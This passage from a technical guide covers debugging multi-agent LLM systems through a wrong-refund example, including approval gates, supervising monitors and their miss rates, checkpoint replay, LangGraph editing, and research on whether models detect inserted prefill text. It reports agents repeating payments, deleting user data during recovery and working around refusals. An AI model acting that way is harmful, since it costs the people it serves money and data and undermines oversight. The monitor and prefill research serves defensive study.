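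The prompts themselves are part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which may mean they are more careful when they have something substantial to judge, although they also reject plans for reasons of taste. Reviewing the plan wouldn't have helped with the refund, because looking up the order and refunding it was a good plan.

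With experience, people move from approving each step to interrupting when something looks wrong. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's usage data, new users fully automate approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. This approach works better for coding, where a developer can often undo a bad edit, than for payments.

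A rule applies the same check to every refund, however long the run lasts. The shop could pause every refund above $100, which would catch refund(480) but miss a wrong refund of $84. A better rule would pause only when the refund differs from the charge on the order. It would catch both errors and send the reviewer few prompts. However, someone has to think of each rule beforehand.

A supervising model can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to check proposed actions before they run, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version, tested on real cases, wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses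 that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns control to a person.

This supervisor might well approve the wrong refund. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, because a malicious web page could otherwise influence its decision, so it would never receive the lookup showing $48. Inside a helper agent, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message, so refund(480) would match an instruction to refund 480. Anthropic partly addresses this by also checking each task when one agent hands it to another. That could help here if the customer's complaint mentioned the amount.

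### Correcting an agent without stopping it

Some supervising models advise an agent without pausing it. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that checks coding agents at fixed intervals for loops, failed tool calls and departures from the user's instructions. The check runs alongside the agent and never blocks it. When it finds a problem, the software adds guidance to the agent's context without showing it to the user.

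Wink reports that agents recovered in 91% of the runs with one intervention and 79% of those with several. Among the agents that didn't recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the guidance (37%). A language model judged the recoveries based on the next 15 steps, and some agents had already recovered before the guidance arrived. A 15-day comparison on live traffic, with Wink switched on for half of it, is better evidence. Its gains were statistically significant but small. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session.

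*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that intervenes when an agent retries a task it has failed. The researchers first tried giving the agent a diagnosis of its mistake at the start of the retry. Most agents followed the diagnosis initially, but fewer than half followed it consistently through the thirteenth tool call. AgentTether therefore also checks the agent during the retry. If the agent stops following the diagnosis, the system adds a reminder to a tool result or inserts a message in the user's name.

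On 83 banking tasks that an agent had failed, it succeeded on 39 within three retries when given only the diagnosis, and on 49 when also given reminders. Adding reminders turned 13 failures into successes and 3 successes into failures. Those 3 tasks had an average of 29.3 interventions each, compared with 11.3 for the 13 that improved. Zhao and colleagues conclude that repeated warnings can make an agent re-plan when it should act. That is plausible, but three tasks are very few, and an agent that is already going wrong will also trigger more warnings. Zhao and colleagues tested only single agents and left teams to future work.

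Neither system would reliably have stopped the refund, because Wink never pauses a call before it runs, and AgentTether's checks come after a tool has run or the agent has written text. For payments and other actions that are hard to undo, the check has to come before the call.

### What the reviewer needs at step 6

Suppose the shop puts an approval gate on the refund tool. The run stops at step 6, and a reviewer receives a prompt with the agent's name, the tool and the argument 480. They would probably approve it. To make a sound decision, they need:

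- the action in plain words with its unit, such as "Pay $480.00 to the customer's card"
- the order record from the shop's database, with order number 480 and amount $48
- the customer's complaint in the original wording
- the route the number took, from the lookup through Records and the Coordinator to Payments
- any other pending calls or queued messages about the same order
- the time of the lookup, and any refund someone has made since
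- whether the shop can get the money back

The first two are enough to reveal this mistake, so the prompt should show them side by side and let reviewers click to see the rest. Reviewers who see a prompt fifty times a day will give a long one no more attention than a short one.

If the reviewer rejects the call, they should give a reason, such as "480 is the order number; the amount is $48." Without that correction, Payments might offer $480 in store credit instead, because agents often try a workaround after a refusal.

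## Saving, restoring and forking the state of a run

If nobody stops the refund at step 6, a developer investigating it later has to return to an earlier step to try anything different. How closely they can restore the run's state at that step depends on what the software saved.

### What a checkpoint must hold

For an agent that only holds conversations, the message history is almost the entire state. Restoring an agent that works on a computer also requires its files and the memory of its running programs, as Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*. If the agent types commands into a terminal, the terminal session has to be restored too, including the current folder, any variables the agent has set and any background jobs. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, says it underestimated this at first. Saving the shell (the program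 that reads the commands) isn't enough, because the terminal device it is attached to also has to be restored.

The parts of a run's state depend on one another. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a Python program with an open connection to a database. If a developer copies the program and its files but not the database, both copies write to the same data. The paper's rule is to save everything the live session depends on, because saving less can corrupt the forked run and copying the whole machine takes too many resources.

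A team's checkpoint also needs every agent's history, the queued messages and any pending calls. The system in *Agent libOS* (2026) saves pending calls in its checkpoints but discards them in a fork. If a developer forked the refund at step 6 there, the refund(480) call would no longer be pending, and Payments would have to propose a call again. Discarding the call stops two branches from making the same payment, but the new branch doesn't start from exactly the saved state.

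### How often to save

AGDebugger, by Epperson and colleagues, saves state only between messages, so a developer can't return to a model call or tool call that an agent makes while handling a message. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files around every model call and tool call. For each model call, it records the exact prompt with the files, and the agent can go back to any of these calls. For the refund, a sensible minimum is a checkpoint before each model call and another before any tool call that changes something outside the team.

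Frequent checkpoints are practical if each one stores only what has changed since the last. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes milliseconds to save or restore files and running programs this way, compared with hundreds of milliseconds to seconds for full copies. But each checkpoint then depends on earlier ones. *Planarian* (2026) describes how CRIU, a Linux tool for saving running programs, can combine one program's recent changes with the older memory of an unrelated program, so that the restored program has the wrong memory.

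### Three ways back to an earlier point

| Method | Cost | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from recorded results | Very little, since no model or tool runs | The software makes a call that isn't in the record, or files are missing because no tool created them |
| Restoring a snapshot of programs and files | Storage, plus milliseconds to minutes per restore | Connections to outside servers are dead, or the data on those servers has changed |
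| Undoing actions one by one | A reverse action for every step, usually written beforehand | An action has no reverse, or the reverse action goes wrong |

Xu and colleagues compare a similar set of methods, but their version of replay reruns the original commands, which is slow when the commands are slow and repeats their effects. For debugging a refund, feeding in recorded results is much safer.

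The methods also work in combination. AgentRewind rebuilds the conversation by replay and the files from a snapshot.

### Replay as an algorithm

Replay needs a layer of software between the agents and everything they call. During the original run, this layer saves each request and its result. To return to a chosen model call, it starts the agents from the beginning and handles each call as follows:

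1. Intercept the call before it reaches the model or the tool.
2. Compare the request with the next one in the record. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full request, makes this quick.
3. If they match, return the recorded result and run nothing.
4. If they differ, stop and report the mismatch.
5. At the chosen call, restore the files, send the request to the real model and run everything live from there.

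Suppose the developer wants a new version of the report from Records at step 4. Three calls come before it: the Coordinator's plan, the call in which Records proposes the lookup, and the lookup itself. The layer returns the recorded results for these three calls and sends the fourth to the model.

Replay is exact when the agents' software is deterministic apart from the results it receives. The state after a call then depends only on the state before it and the result, so sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, rₜ). If the replay begins in the same state s₀ and supplies the same results r₀, …, rₖ₋₁, it must reach the same state sₖ. The model's randomness doesn't matter, because its replies are among the recorded results. In practice this requires that:

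- the code, instructions and tool descriptions are the same up to the chosen point
- everything unpredictable is in the record, including clock readings, random numbers and the order in which parallel agents' messages arrived
- the recorded results are complete, with nothing cut or redacted
- something else restores the files, because a recorded "file saved" doesn't save a file

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that stored responses aren't enough if the agent makes different calls during a replay, so unmatched calls need an explicit rule. The safest rule is to stop the replay, because making a live call instead could cause it to diverge from the original run without anyone noticing. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing repairs, runs chosen calls live, serves the rest from the record, and checks the number of calls.

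The guarantee ends at the chosen point. Companies change the models they host, so *NovaFabric* (2026) treats re-running a prompt a month later as a new experiment. The system also has an experimental mode for substituting results in a recorded run. In this mode, a changed model reply reaches the re-run program, but a changed tool result alters only the saved output. A developer who corrected the order lookup this way would see the correction in the file, but the agents would not have received it.

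Zhuang and colleagues tested whether returning to an earlier checkpoint helps an agent finish long engineering tasks. An agent using GPT-5.4 attempted 82 tasks and, after each failed submission, learned the first requirement it had missed. It completed 62.2% of the tasks by continuing from its current state, 78.0% by starting over with notes on earlier attempts, and 87.8% when it could return to a checkpoint with notes. Starting over with notes therefore produced more than half of the improvement. The notes also differed, since the agent wrote its own when it returned to a checkpoint but received notes taken from the evaluator's output when it started over. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the agent completed 51.2% of the tasks when it could return to a checkpoint and 43.1% when it started over, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

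AgentRewind restores only the agent's working folder, and not always completely. If the folder is a Git repository, AgentRewind restores the files but not the Git history. An agent that reads the history could find the work that the rewind was meant to undo, so the new branch of the run would not be independent of the old one.

### Snapshots of programs and files

Xu and colleagues measured how long common tools take to save and restore an environment after 2 GB of changes:

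| Tool | What it saves | 2 GB of memory | 2 GB of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | Running programs | 1.4 s | – |
| Docker | Files | – | 6.9 s |
| Podman | Files | – | 12.9 s |
| Podman with CRIU | Both | 18.2 s | 26.6 s |
| Their own prototype | Both | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |

A virtual machine on Amazon's cloud took 353 seconds with no changes. These delays are tolerable for someone testing a single edit, but they add up over dozens of branches.

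The tests used isolated machines. In real use, a restored program may resume with a connection that the server has since closed. Agents may also share files, so restoring the files for one agent can erase another's work. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes reports of this problem from users of the coding tool Cursor.

DAPLab's StateFork gives developers one set of commands for building an environment, running programs in it, and saving and restoring it. The same agent can then run on Docker, Podman, CRIU, several kinds of virtual machine or DAPLab's own backend, Waypoint. Waypoint saves file changes, running programs and the terminal session together.

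DAPLab compared the backends on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, using a search method that repeatedly returns to promising intermediate states. With Docker, the search did about as well as making 20 separate attempts from scratch and keeping the best, which solved under 30% of the tasks in more than two hours. Podman with CRIU did worse, even though it saves more than Docker. DAPLab attributes this to slower checkpoints and the missing terminal session, which confused the agent. Waypoint matched the 20 attempts in under ten minutes and went on to beat them. It is faster than the other backends and also saves more of the state, so the comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. The Podman result suggests that restoring files and only some of the remaining state can be worse than restoring files alone.

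Browsers are even harder to restore, because part of a page's state is on someone else's server. Epperson and colleagues settle for what they call a "good enough" checkpoint. Each agent in AGDebugger has one function that saves its state and another that loads it, and the agent's developer decides what state to include. The web-browsing agent recovers only the page address and scroll position, so it looks at the page again before it continues.

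This works for an agent reading a table of baseball statistics but would work badly for one halfway through a form. The reloaded form might be empty while the agent's history still shows the first five fields as filled in. *TClone* (2026) instead copies a live desktop, including its open windows and browser sessions, but the copy can't include a website's servers.

### Replays, forks and subgraphs in LangGraph

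LangGraph uses "replay" differently, to mean re-sampling. According to LangChain, replaying from a checkpoint skips the nodes before it, whose results are already saved, and runs everything after it again, including model calls and requests to outside services. A developer who expected recorded results and replayed the refund from just before step 7 could send the customer another $480.

To make a fork, the developer calls `update_state` on an old checkpoint with the values they want to change, then invokes the graph with no input. `update_state` creates a new checkpoint and leaves the original history intact, so the developer can compare both versions.

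LangGraph attributes the change to one of the graph's nodes and continues with the steps after it. It usually identifies the right node, but the developer may have to name it if several nodes ran in parallel. Naming a later node skips the steps in between. If the developer corrected the report from Records but attributed the change to Payments, the Coordinator could confirm a refund that nobody had made. LangGraph also applies the node's rule for combining new values with old ones. If that rule adds messages to the end of a list, the correction may appear below the incorrect message instead of replacing it.

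Teams often build each agent as a subgraph, a smaller graph inside the main one. By default, LangGraph treats a whole subgraph as one step with one checkpoint. If the Records agent were a subgraph with the default setting, the developer could return to the point before it started, but not to the point between its lookup and its report. Resuming from the earlier point would repeat the lookup, and the database might have changed since. To get checkpoints inside Records, the developer has to give the subgraph its own checkpointer before the run.

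### Shepherd

*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python system that saves an agent and its environment together. The system is designed for agents that supervise other agents, but a person could use the same operations. Every action creates one event when the agent issues it and another when the result arrives. A supervisor can watch these events, fork the run, merge a successful branch back or discard a failed one. It can also stop some actions before they take effect. But emails and other irreversible actions take effect as soon as the agent issues them, so an irreversible payment would still need an approval gate.

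A fork places a new layer over the existing files and stores only what changes afterwards. On environments from 42 MB to 5.8 GB, forking took 134 to 143 milliseconds, which is about a fifth as long as Docker's `commit` command and 2–3% of a typical agent turn. A full copy of the largest environment would take about 53 seconds. These timings cover only forking the file layer, so they don't measure how long it takes to save a large running program. Speed also depends on the hosting service. Forks took about 0.9 seconds on Modal, and on Prime Intellect the system has to copy the whole working folder.

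Forking also makes model calls cheaper. Providers cache the beginnings of recent prompts and charge less when the same text is sent again, and a fork keeps the beginning of the prompt identical. When Yu and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on eight tasks, about 95% of the prompt came from the cache once there were at least two branches, and costs fell by roughly 70%. The cache expires after five minutes, so a developer who spends longer than that on an edit may pay full price again.

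The test of the live supervisor is the most relevant to teams. It used CooperBench, in which two coding agents add different features to the same project and their changes conflict. A pair passes if both features work after the software merges the changes. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the supervisor received a summary of what both had done every five seconds.

| Arrangement | Pairs that passed (of 479) | Average time |
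|---|---|---|
| Two agents that message each other | 28.8% | 19.8 min |
| Two agents supervised by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.3% | 21.2 min |
| Two agents supervised by Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.7% | 24.2 min |
| One agent that builds both features | 57.2% | 28.4 min |

Supervision nearly doubled the pass rate, but only to about the level of a single agent working alone, with a time saving of around 15%. Restoring state probably explains little of the gain. The Opus supervisor sent a worker guidance in 39.2% of pairs and restarted a worker's session in 31.5%, sometimes from a copy of the other worker's files. It rolled a worker's files back to the start in only 4.6%. It was also a stronger model than the workers and could watch both of them. Yu and colleagues call the result a proof of existence and don't claim that it requires Shepherd. They also note that on short tasks a supervisor can cost more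 than the workers.

Shepherd can also test changes to an agent workflow by re-running only the part that a change affects. An automatic optimiser that works this way scored highest on four of five benchmarks and took 27–58% less time than MetaHarness, which re-runs the whole workflow. This approach saves no time when a change affects every step, as a new general instruction would. In another experiment, a model read successful runs and chose a point in each to return to and a hint to add. Re-running from that point with the hint produced a shorter successful run for 68–82% of the originals, although the hints often named the file to edit.

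Yu and colleagues support part of the design with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proofs cover a small abstract model of how traces grow and replay. They don't cover ordinary Python code, model outputs, shell commands, the sandbox or replay with several branches, so the evidence that real restores are exact comes from tests. In the main test, the restored files matched their earlier state in all 12 trials.

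### Actions that cannot be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which software can only partly restore. For example, software can restore an edited file if it kept a copy, and it can cancel a booking, possibly for a fee, but it can't unsend an email.

For the cases in between, developers use the saga, a method from databases. Each step has a compensating action that undoes its effect, and after a failure the software runs these actions in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to work out the inputs for these actions. In the refund example, a model that had already confused 480 with 48 would have to decide how much money to take back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance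 of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that in a multi-agent system, undoing one agent's actions may also require coordination with others that have acted in the meantime.

Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Where one exists, the interface should make its limits clear. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a preview that shows users which effects a rollback won't reverse before they confirm it.

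Restoring a checkpoint can also make an agent repeat an action. In *ACRFence*, Zheng and colleagues had an agent transfer money at a simulated bank, then restored the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent paid again in all 10 trials, but in none of the 10 trials without a restore. The bank was set up to reject duplicates, but it didn't catch these because the agent generated a new reference number each time. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found user reports of repeated or leftover effects in all of them.

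Similar harm occurs without checkpoints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied cases where an agent's code failed after making some of its changes, and the agent rewrote the code and carried on. They estimate that about a quarter of these recoveries caused lasting harm. In their sample, two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an earlier effect, and the others deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the cases came from a simulated shop, and few involved models from 2026, so current agents may do better or worse.

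An identifier on each payment prevents duplicates only if the repeated request carries the same one. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, the model kept generating new identifiers for the same operation. They also considered computing the identifier from the content of the call. This would have caught every harmful change in about half of the harmful recoveries, but it would also have matched changes that the task required. For the refund, it seems better for the software to create the identifier from the complaint number and store it where a restore doesn't affect it.

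If nobody knows whether a payment went through, the software should check before it tries again. A check can miss a payment that hasn't appeared yet, so *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) recommends reusing the original identifier for the retry, which makes a late duplicate harmless.

Experiments are safer when the agents have no access to real services. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which agents can change copies of files and databases, and a simulated tool returns the same kind of response as the real one without carrying out the action. Developers have to reset the simulated data before each branch, or a refund issued in the first branch will still be on record when the second starts. They should also count the transactions, because a scoring program can miss duplicates. Trofimov and Novikov cite research in which the scoring program of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service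 agents, accepted a duplicated refund.

### Restoring the refund after step 7

Suppose the developer restores the checkpoint from just before step 4, corrects the report to "order 480, amount $48", and lets the team continue with the real payment tool.

| | Before the restore | After the restore | After the corrected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund in the agents' histories | $480 | None | $48 |
| Money the customer has received | $480 | $480 | $528 |

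The new branch looks like a success because its trace shows a correct report, a correct refund and an accurate confirmation. But the shop has now paid $480 more than it owed. If the checkpoint included the shop's database, restoring it would make matters worse, because it would also erase the shop's record of the first payment.

Reusing the first payment's identifier would prevent the extra $48. The payment service would return the old result or report that the amounts conflict, depending on its rules. In either case, the customer would still have $480.

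The real payment can also spoil the experiment. If an agent in the new branch checks the payment service and finds a $480 refund, it may decide that the customer needs nothing more. The developer wanted to test whether a better report leads to the right refund, but would instead see how the team handles a customer who has already been refunded too much.

The developer should therefore run the branch with a simulated payment service that has no refund on record. Recovering the $432 is a separate job for a person, who can contact the customer and check what the shop is allowed to charge.

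## Editing messages, plans and memory

Once the developer has restored a checkpoint and set up a simulated payment service, they can change one part of the refund run and let the agents continue. What they can learn from the new branch depends on what they change.

### Choosing what to change

| Part to change | Example in the refund run | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A message | Records reports "order 480, amount $48" | The other agents pay the right amount if the report is clear |
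| The plan | The Coordinator plans to compare the refund with the charge | The team failed because it had no such check |
| Stored memory | The developer deletes a note that this customer once received $480 | The note made $480 look normal |
| A tool's arguments | Payments calls refund(48) | Everything after the payment works properly |
| A tool's result | The lookup returns order number 7315 | Nobody noticed the mistake because 480 looks like a price |
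| The system prompt | Records has a standing rule to label every number | A general rule prevents this kind of mistake |
| The model | A stronger model runs Records | The mistake depends on the model |

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an agent receives with every model call.

Editing a step doesn't show why the agent took it. If the developer rewrites the report at step 4 and the customer gets $48, the later agents can evidently use a clear report, but the developer still doesn't know why Records sent a bare number. Similarly, changing refund(480) to refund(48) only corrects the payment by hand. To find out why an agent acted as it did, the developer has to change something the agent received beforehand, such as a request, a tool's result or its system prompt.

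Each branch should contain only one change. If the developer rewrites the request and also switches to a stronger model, a correct refund could be due to either. The edit should also add as little information as possible. A request that includes the $48 figure gives Records the answer, so the branch would no longer test whether Records can report it.

### Rewriting the request at step 2

Suppose the Coordinator's original message at step 2 was "Look up this customer's order and report back." The developer changes it to "Look up this customer's order. Report the order number and the amount charged, and label each one." The new request contains neither number, so Records still has to find both and report them correctly. There are three likely outcomes:

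- Records replies "order number 480, amount $48" and the customer gets $48. The vague request probably contributed to the mistake, and the new wording is a candidate for a repair.
- Records labels both numbers, but the Coordinator still tells Payments to refund 480. The Coordinator has a fault of its own, which the vague report had hidden.
- Records still replies "480". It may have ignored the instruction, or the edit may never have reached it, so the developer should check the recorded prompt before blaming the model.

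As with any single branch, a correct refund could also be luck.

### Applying the edit in LangGraph

In LangGraph, the developer makes the change with `update_state`. For the request at step 2, assuming the agents share one list of messages, the code could look like this:

```python
history = list(graph.get_state_history(config))     # newest first
point = next(s for s in history if s.next == ("records",))

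old = point.values["messages"][-1]                  # the vague request
new = AIMessage(content=NEW_REQUEST, id=old.id)     # same ID as the old one

fork = graph.update_state(point.config, {"messages": [new]},
                          as_node="coordinator")
print(graph.get_state(fork))                        # check before running
graph.invoke(None, fork)
```

The first two lines find the checkpoint at which Records was about to run. The history lists the newest checkpoint first, so this code picks the latest match, which would be the wrong one if the Coordinator had consulted Records again later.

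The line that reuses the old message's ID is easy to leave out. Each field's merging rule, called a reducer, determines whether an edit replaces the old value. In an example from LangChain's *Checkpointers*, `foo` holds text and has no reducer, while `bar` holds a list and has a reducer that joins lists. If `foo` is "b" and `bar` is ["a", "b"], an update with "x" for `foo` and ["x"] for `bar` replaces the text with "x" but adds to the list, producing ["a", "b", "x"].

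Message lists usually have their own reducer. LangChain's *add_messages* appends a new message to the list unless it has the same ID as an existing message, in which case it replaces that message. If the edited request didn't keep the old ID, Records would receive the vague request followed by the precise one, and the branch would test a repeated request instead of a clearer one.

In the JavaScript version, LangChain's *addMessages* also describes how to delete one message by its ID or clear the whole list. For other lists, such as a plan with several steps, LangChain's *Overwrite* describes a wrapper that bypasses the reducer and replaces the whole value.

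Here, the `as_node` argument attributes the edit to the Coordinator, so Records runs next. According to LangChain's *Use time-travel*, the argument also works on a thread with no history. A developer can therefore write a state by hand, attribute it to the Coordinator and test Records without running the rest of the team first.

Printing the new checkpoint before running it catches most mistakes. The checkpoint should contain one request, not two, and list `records` as the next node. LangGraph marks every checkpoint that `update_state` creates, so a developer can later find all the edits in a thread.

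`update_state` can change only what the application keeps in the graph's state. The system prompt and model are usually set in the node's code. To test a different prompt or model, the developer changes the code and then resumes from the old checkpoint.

### Applying the edit in AGDebugger

Epperson and colleagues designed AGDebugger to work on messages instead of a shared state. The developer opens an earlier message, rewrites it in place and saves it. The software then takes four steps:

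1. It starts a new session, which shares the messages before the edit with the original session.
2. It restores every agent to its saved state from just before the message went out for handling.
3. It puts the edited message back in the queue.
4. When the developer resumes the run, it delivers the message and the agents continue live.

A developer can also reset to a message and re-run the session from there without editing the message. An overview shows each session as a column of blocks, one per message, and aligns the columns so the developer can see where a branch begins to differ. Colours can show the type of message, the sender or the recipient. For benchmark tasks, a tick or a cross shows whether the session ended with the right answer.

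Requeueing avoids LangGraph's merging problem because the recipient hasn't received the old message yet. If an agent's code exposes its system prompt or model as a setting, the developer can also change it in the interface, and the change applies to every later message.

### When the old text survives

By step 6, the histories of all three agents contain the wrong number, and so does the pending call. If the developer restores the checkpoint from step 6 and corrects only the report, Payments still has an instruction to refund 480 and will probably carry it out. The developer might then conclude that a clear report makes no difference, when the correction came too late to affect the payment.

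The remedy is to go back to just before any agent read the old text. Even then, the sender may keep its own copy. If the Coordinator's software adds each message to the Coordinator's history when sending it, an edit in AGDebugger changes the message Records receives but not the copy in that history. The Coordinator would later read its original vague request followed by a labelled answer. That is harmless here, but a more drastic edit could leave the Coordinator with a reply that doesn't match its question.

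The layout of a LangGraph application determines where such copies can be. Developers often use subgraphs to give each agent a private message history, and an edit to the main graph's messages doesn't change what a subgraph has already saved. LangChain's *use subgraphs* explains that a subgraph with its own checkpointer can also build up history from one call to the next. LangChain's *Subagents* describes an arrangement in which the main agent keeps the whole conversation and the subagents keep no memory between calls, so the main agent's history is the first place to look for copies.

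Long-term memory is a more serious problem because restoring a checkpoint may leave it unchanged. LangChain's *Persistence* distinguishes checkpoints, which belong to one thread, from stores, which hold data outside the graph's state and share it across threads. If the Coordinator saved the note "refunded $480 on order 480" at the end of the original run, a fork from step 2 could read it, even though the note did not exist at step 2. To prevent this, the developer should give each branch its own copy of the store as it was at the checkpoint.

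The developer can search the new branch's recorded prompts for remaining copies of the old sentence. This search will miss summaries that paraphrase it and anything in encrypted reasoning, which providers don't let users edit.

### How developers used AGDebugger

Before building the tool, Epperson and colleagues interviewed five Microsoft developers with experience of multi-agent systems. The developers described three problems:

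- They read each run as one long text file after it had finished, often with 50 to 100 messages or more.
- They couldn't stop the agents midway and try something else. Runs often began with a reasonable plan and a few correct steps and then got stuck, and the developers wanted to return to the last good point.
- Four of the five found it slow to test changes to an agent's configuration. Each test meant starting the run again from the beginning, often several times because the error didn't always recur.

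Fourteen other people, all from Microsoft, then took part in two studies. Both studies used the two failed runs from the first section, one on baseball statistics and one on presidents' birthplaces.

In the first study, six participants had 15 minutes to look for the errors in each of the two runs. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version, without resets or the overview, for the other. They read for about ten minutes before their first edit. Five of the six preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit and reset messages, but participants described the errors equally well with both. However, a study with six people and 15 minutes per run could easily miss a moderate benefit.

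In the second study, eight new participants received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. They made 24 edits:

| Kind of edit | Number | Example from the baseball run |
|---|---|---|
| More specific instructions | 14 | Sort the table by walks and read the first row, instead of finding the player with the most walks |
| Simpler instructions | 5 | Ask only who the player was, and leave the player's statistics for later |
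| A different plan | 5 | Suggest a Python library for baseball statistics |

Participants rated the ability to reset messages at 4.9 out of 5, and the overview and the ability to send new messages both at 4.1. But only two of the eight got the right answer. The ratings show that people liked editing and found it informative, but not that it reliably repaired a run. The participants also worked for the company that built the tool.

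Both successful participants edited messages near the start of the run. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort the table first. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less influence because the model's context already contains many earlier messages. This is plausible, but two successes are very little evidence, and an early edit also leaves more steps that can turn out differently. The study did not systematically compare edited runs with unedited re-runs, but luck is a less likely explanation than usual because the agents had consistently failed both tasks.

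The successful edits don't establish what caused the original failures. The web-browsing agent succeeded when it was told how to do the task, by sorting the table, but the original instruction may have been adequate for an agent that read tables better.

Many participants couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because the model's replies varied anyway and some edits had no visible effect until several messages later. One participant, after several attempts, added "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE" to a message. Others asked the web-browsing agent to visit three websites before replying, which failed because its design allows only one action per instruction. Participants learn more about the edit from such a failure than about the original fault. Nobody changed a system prompt or a model, apparently because they feared breaking an agent whose code they didn't know.

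### Whether models recognise inserted text

An edit can also fail, or appear to succeed, because of how a model reacts to text it didn't write. Records receives the new request at step 2 as ordinary input from another agent. If the developer also updates the Coordinator's history, the same sentence appears there as the Coordinator's own. Researchers often do the same when they test models, by writing part of a model's output and letting it continue. This is called prefilling.

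Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can recognise such text. In one experiment, they gave 14 models conversations from two public collections and asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that a particular message came from a different source than the rest. Of the 2,772 items, 396 were unchanged. In the other 2,376, they had replaced one of the assistant's messages, usually with one by a different model.

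They scored the ratings with a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen replaced message gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(r_replaced > r_original) + ½ · P(r_replaced = r_original)

A score of 1 means that every replaced message gets a higher suspicion rating than every original, and guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.80, so if given one replaced message and one original, it would rate the replaced one higher about four times in five. The share of edits it would catch depends on how high a rating counts as an alarm, so it isn't necessarily 80%. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.59. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, so it generally rated the replaced messages as less suspicious than the originals.

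When asked simply to continue the conversation, each model mentioned a replacement in fewer than 1% of its replies, at about the same rate whether or not there was one. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers inserted an unrelated passage about software. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 100 out of 100 for tampering when asked, but ignored it when simply continuing the conversation. In another conversation, the model rated a formal, heavily structured insertion 85 out of 100, but imitated its style when continuing. A developer's writing style could influence an agent in the same way.

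This experiment differs from debugging in two ways. The rest of each conversation came from the public collections, not the tested model, so the models were judging whether a message fitted the messages around it, not whether they had written it. The researchers also replaced whole messages, whereas a developer may change one sentence. Small edits are probably harder to spot, and even Opus 4.6 was poor at identifying which sentences came from elsewhere. But the newer Claude and GPT models generally did better than the older ones, so current models may recognise more edits.

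### Edits that a model doesn't follow

Wang and colleagues also tested models on their own answers. They collected everyday choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, on which a model gave the same answer to all seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text favouring the other option, in one version as a complete earlier reply, and asked for a final answer. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice and whether, when asked, it said the inserted text wasn't its own.

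Models often showed one of these reactions without the other. In 28% of the trials with an inserted reply, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice but still accepted the inserted reply as its own. It identified the insertion and went along with it anyway in only 4%. Across eight models and all kinds of insertion, detecting inserted text was almost uncorrelated with resisting it (r = 0.08).

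A model may return to its usual answer because it strongly prefers that answer, or because a follow-up question invites it to reconsider, without having noticed the edit. Whether or not it noticed, the result is the same for someone debugging the run. Suppose the developer rewrites the Coordinator's plan to offer store credit, and the Coordinator pays a refund anyway. The plan may have no influence on the Coordinator's actions, or the model may have returned to what it would normally do. The developer can't tell which from the branch alone.

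In longer agent runs, models used clues that had little to do with authorship. Some were more likely to accept a programming run as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 said nearly all programming runs weren't its own, including most of the successful ones it had produced. The evaluation software had also added hidden formatting tags when it reloaded saved messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and the rates of claimed authorship changed when the researchers removed the tags.

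Saving and reloading an agent's history could cause the same problem by accident. Comparing the raw request in the new branch with the original can help catch this. The two should be identical up to the edit, including spaces, tags and message IDs.

### Uncertainty after foreign text

Inserted text can affect a model even if the model never mentions it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

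H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
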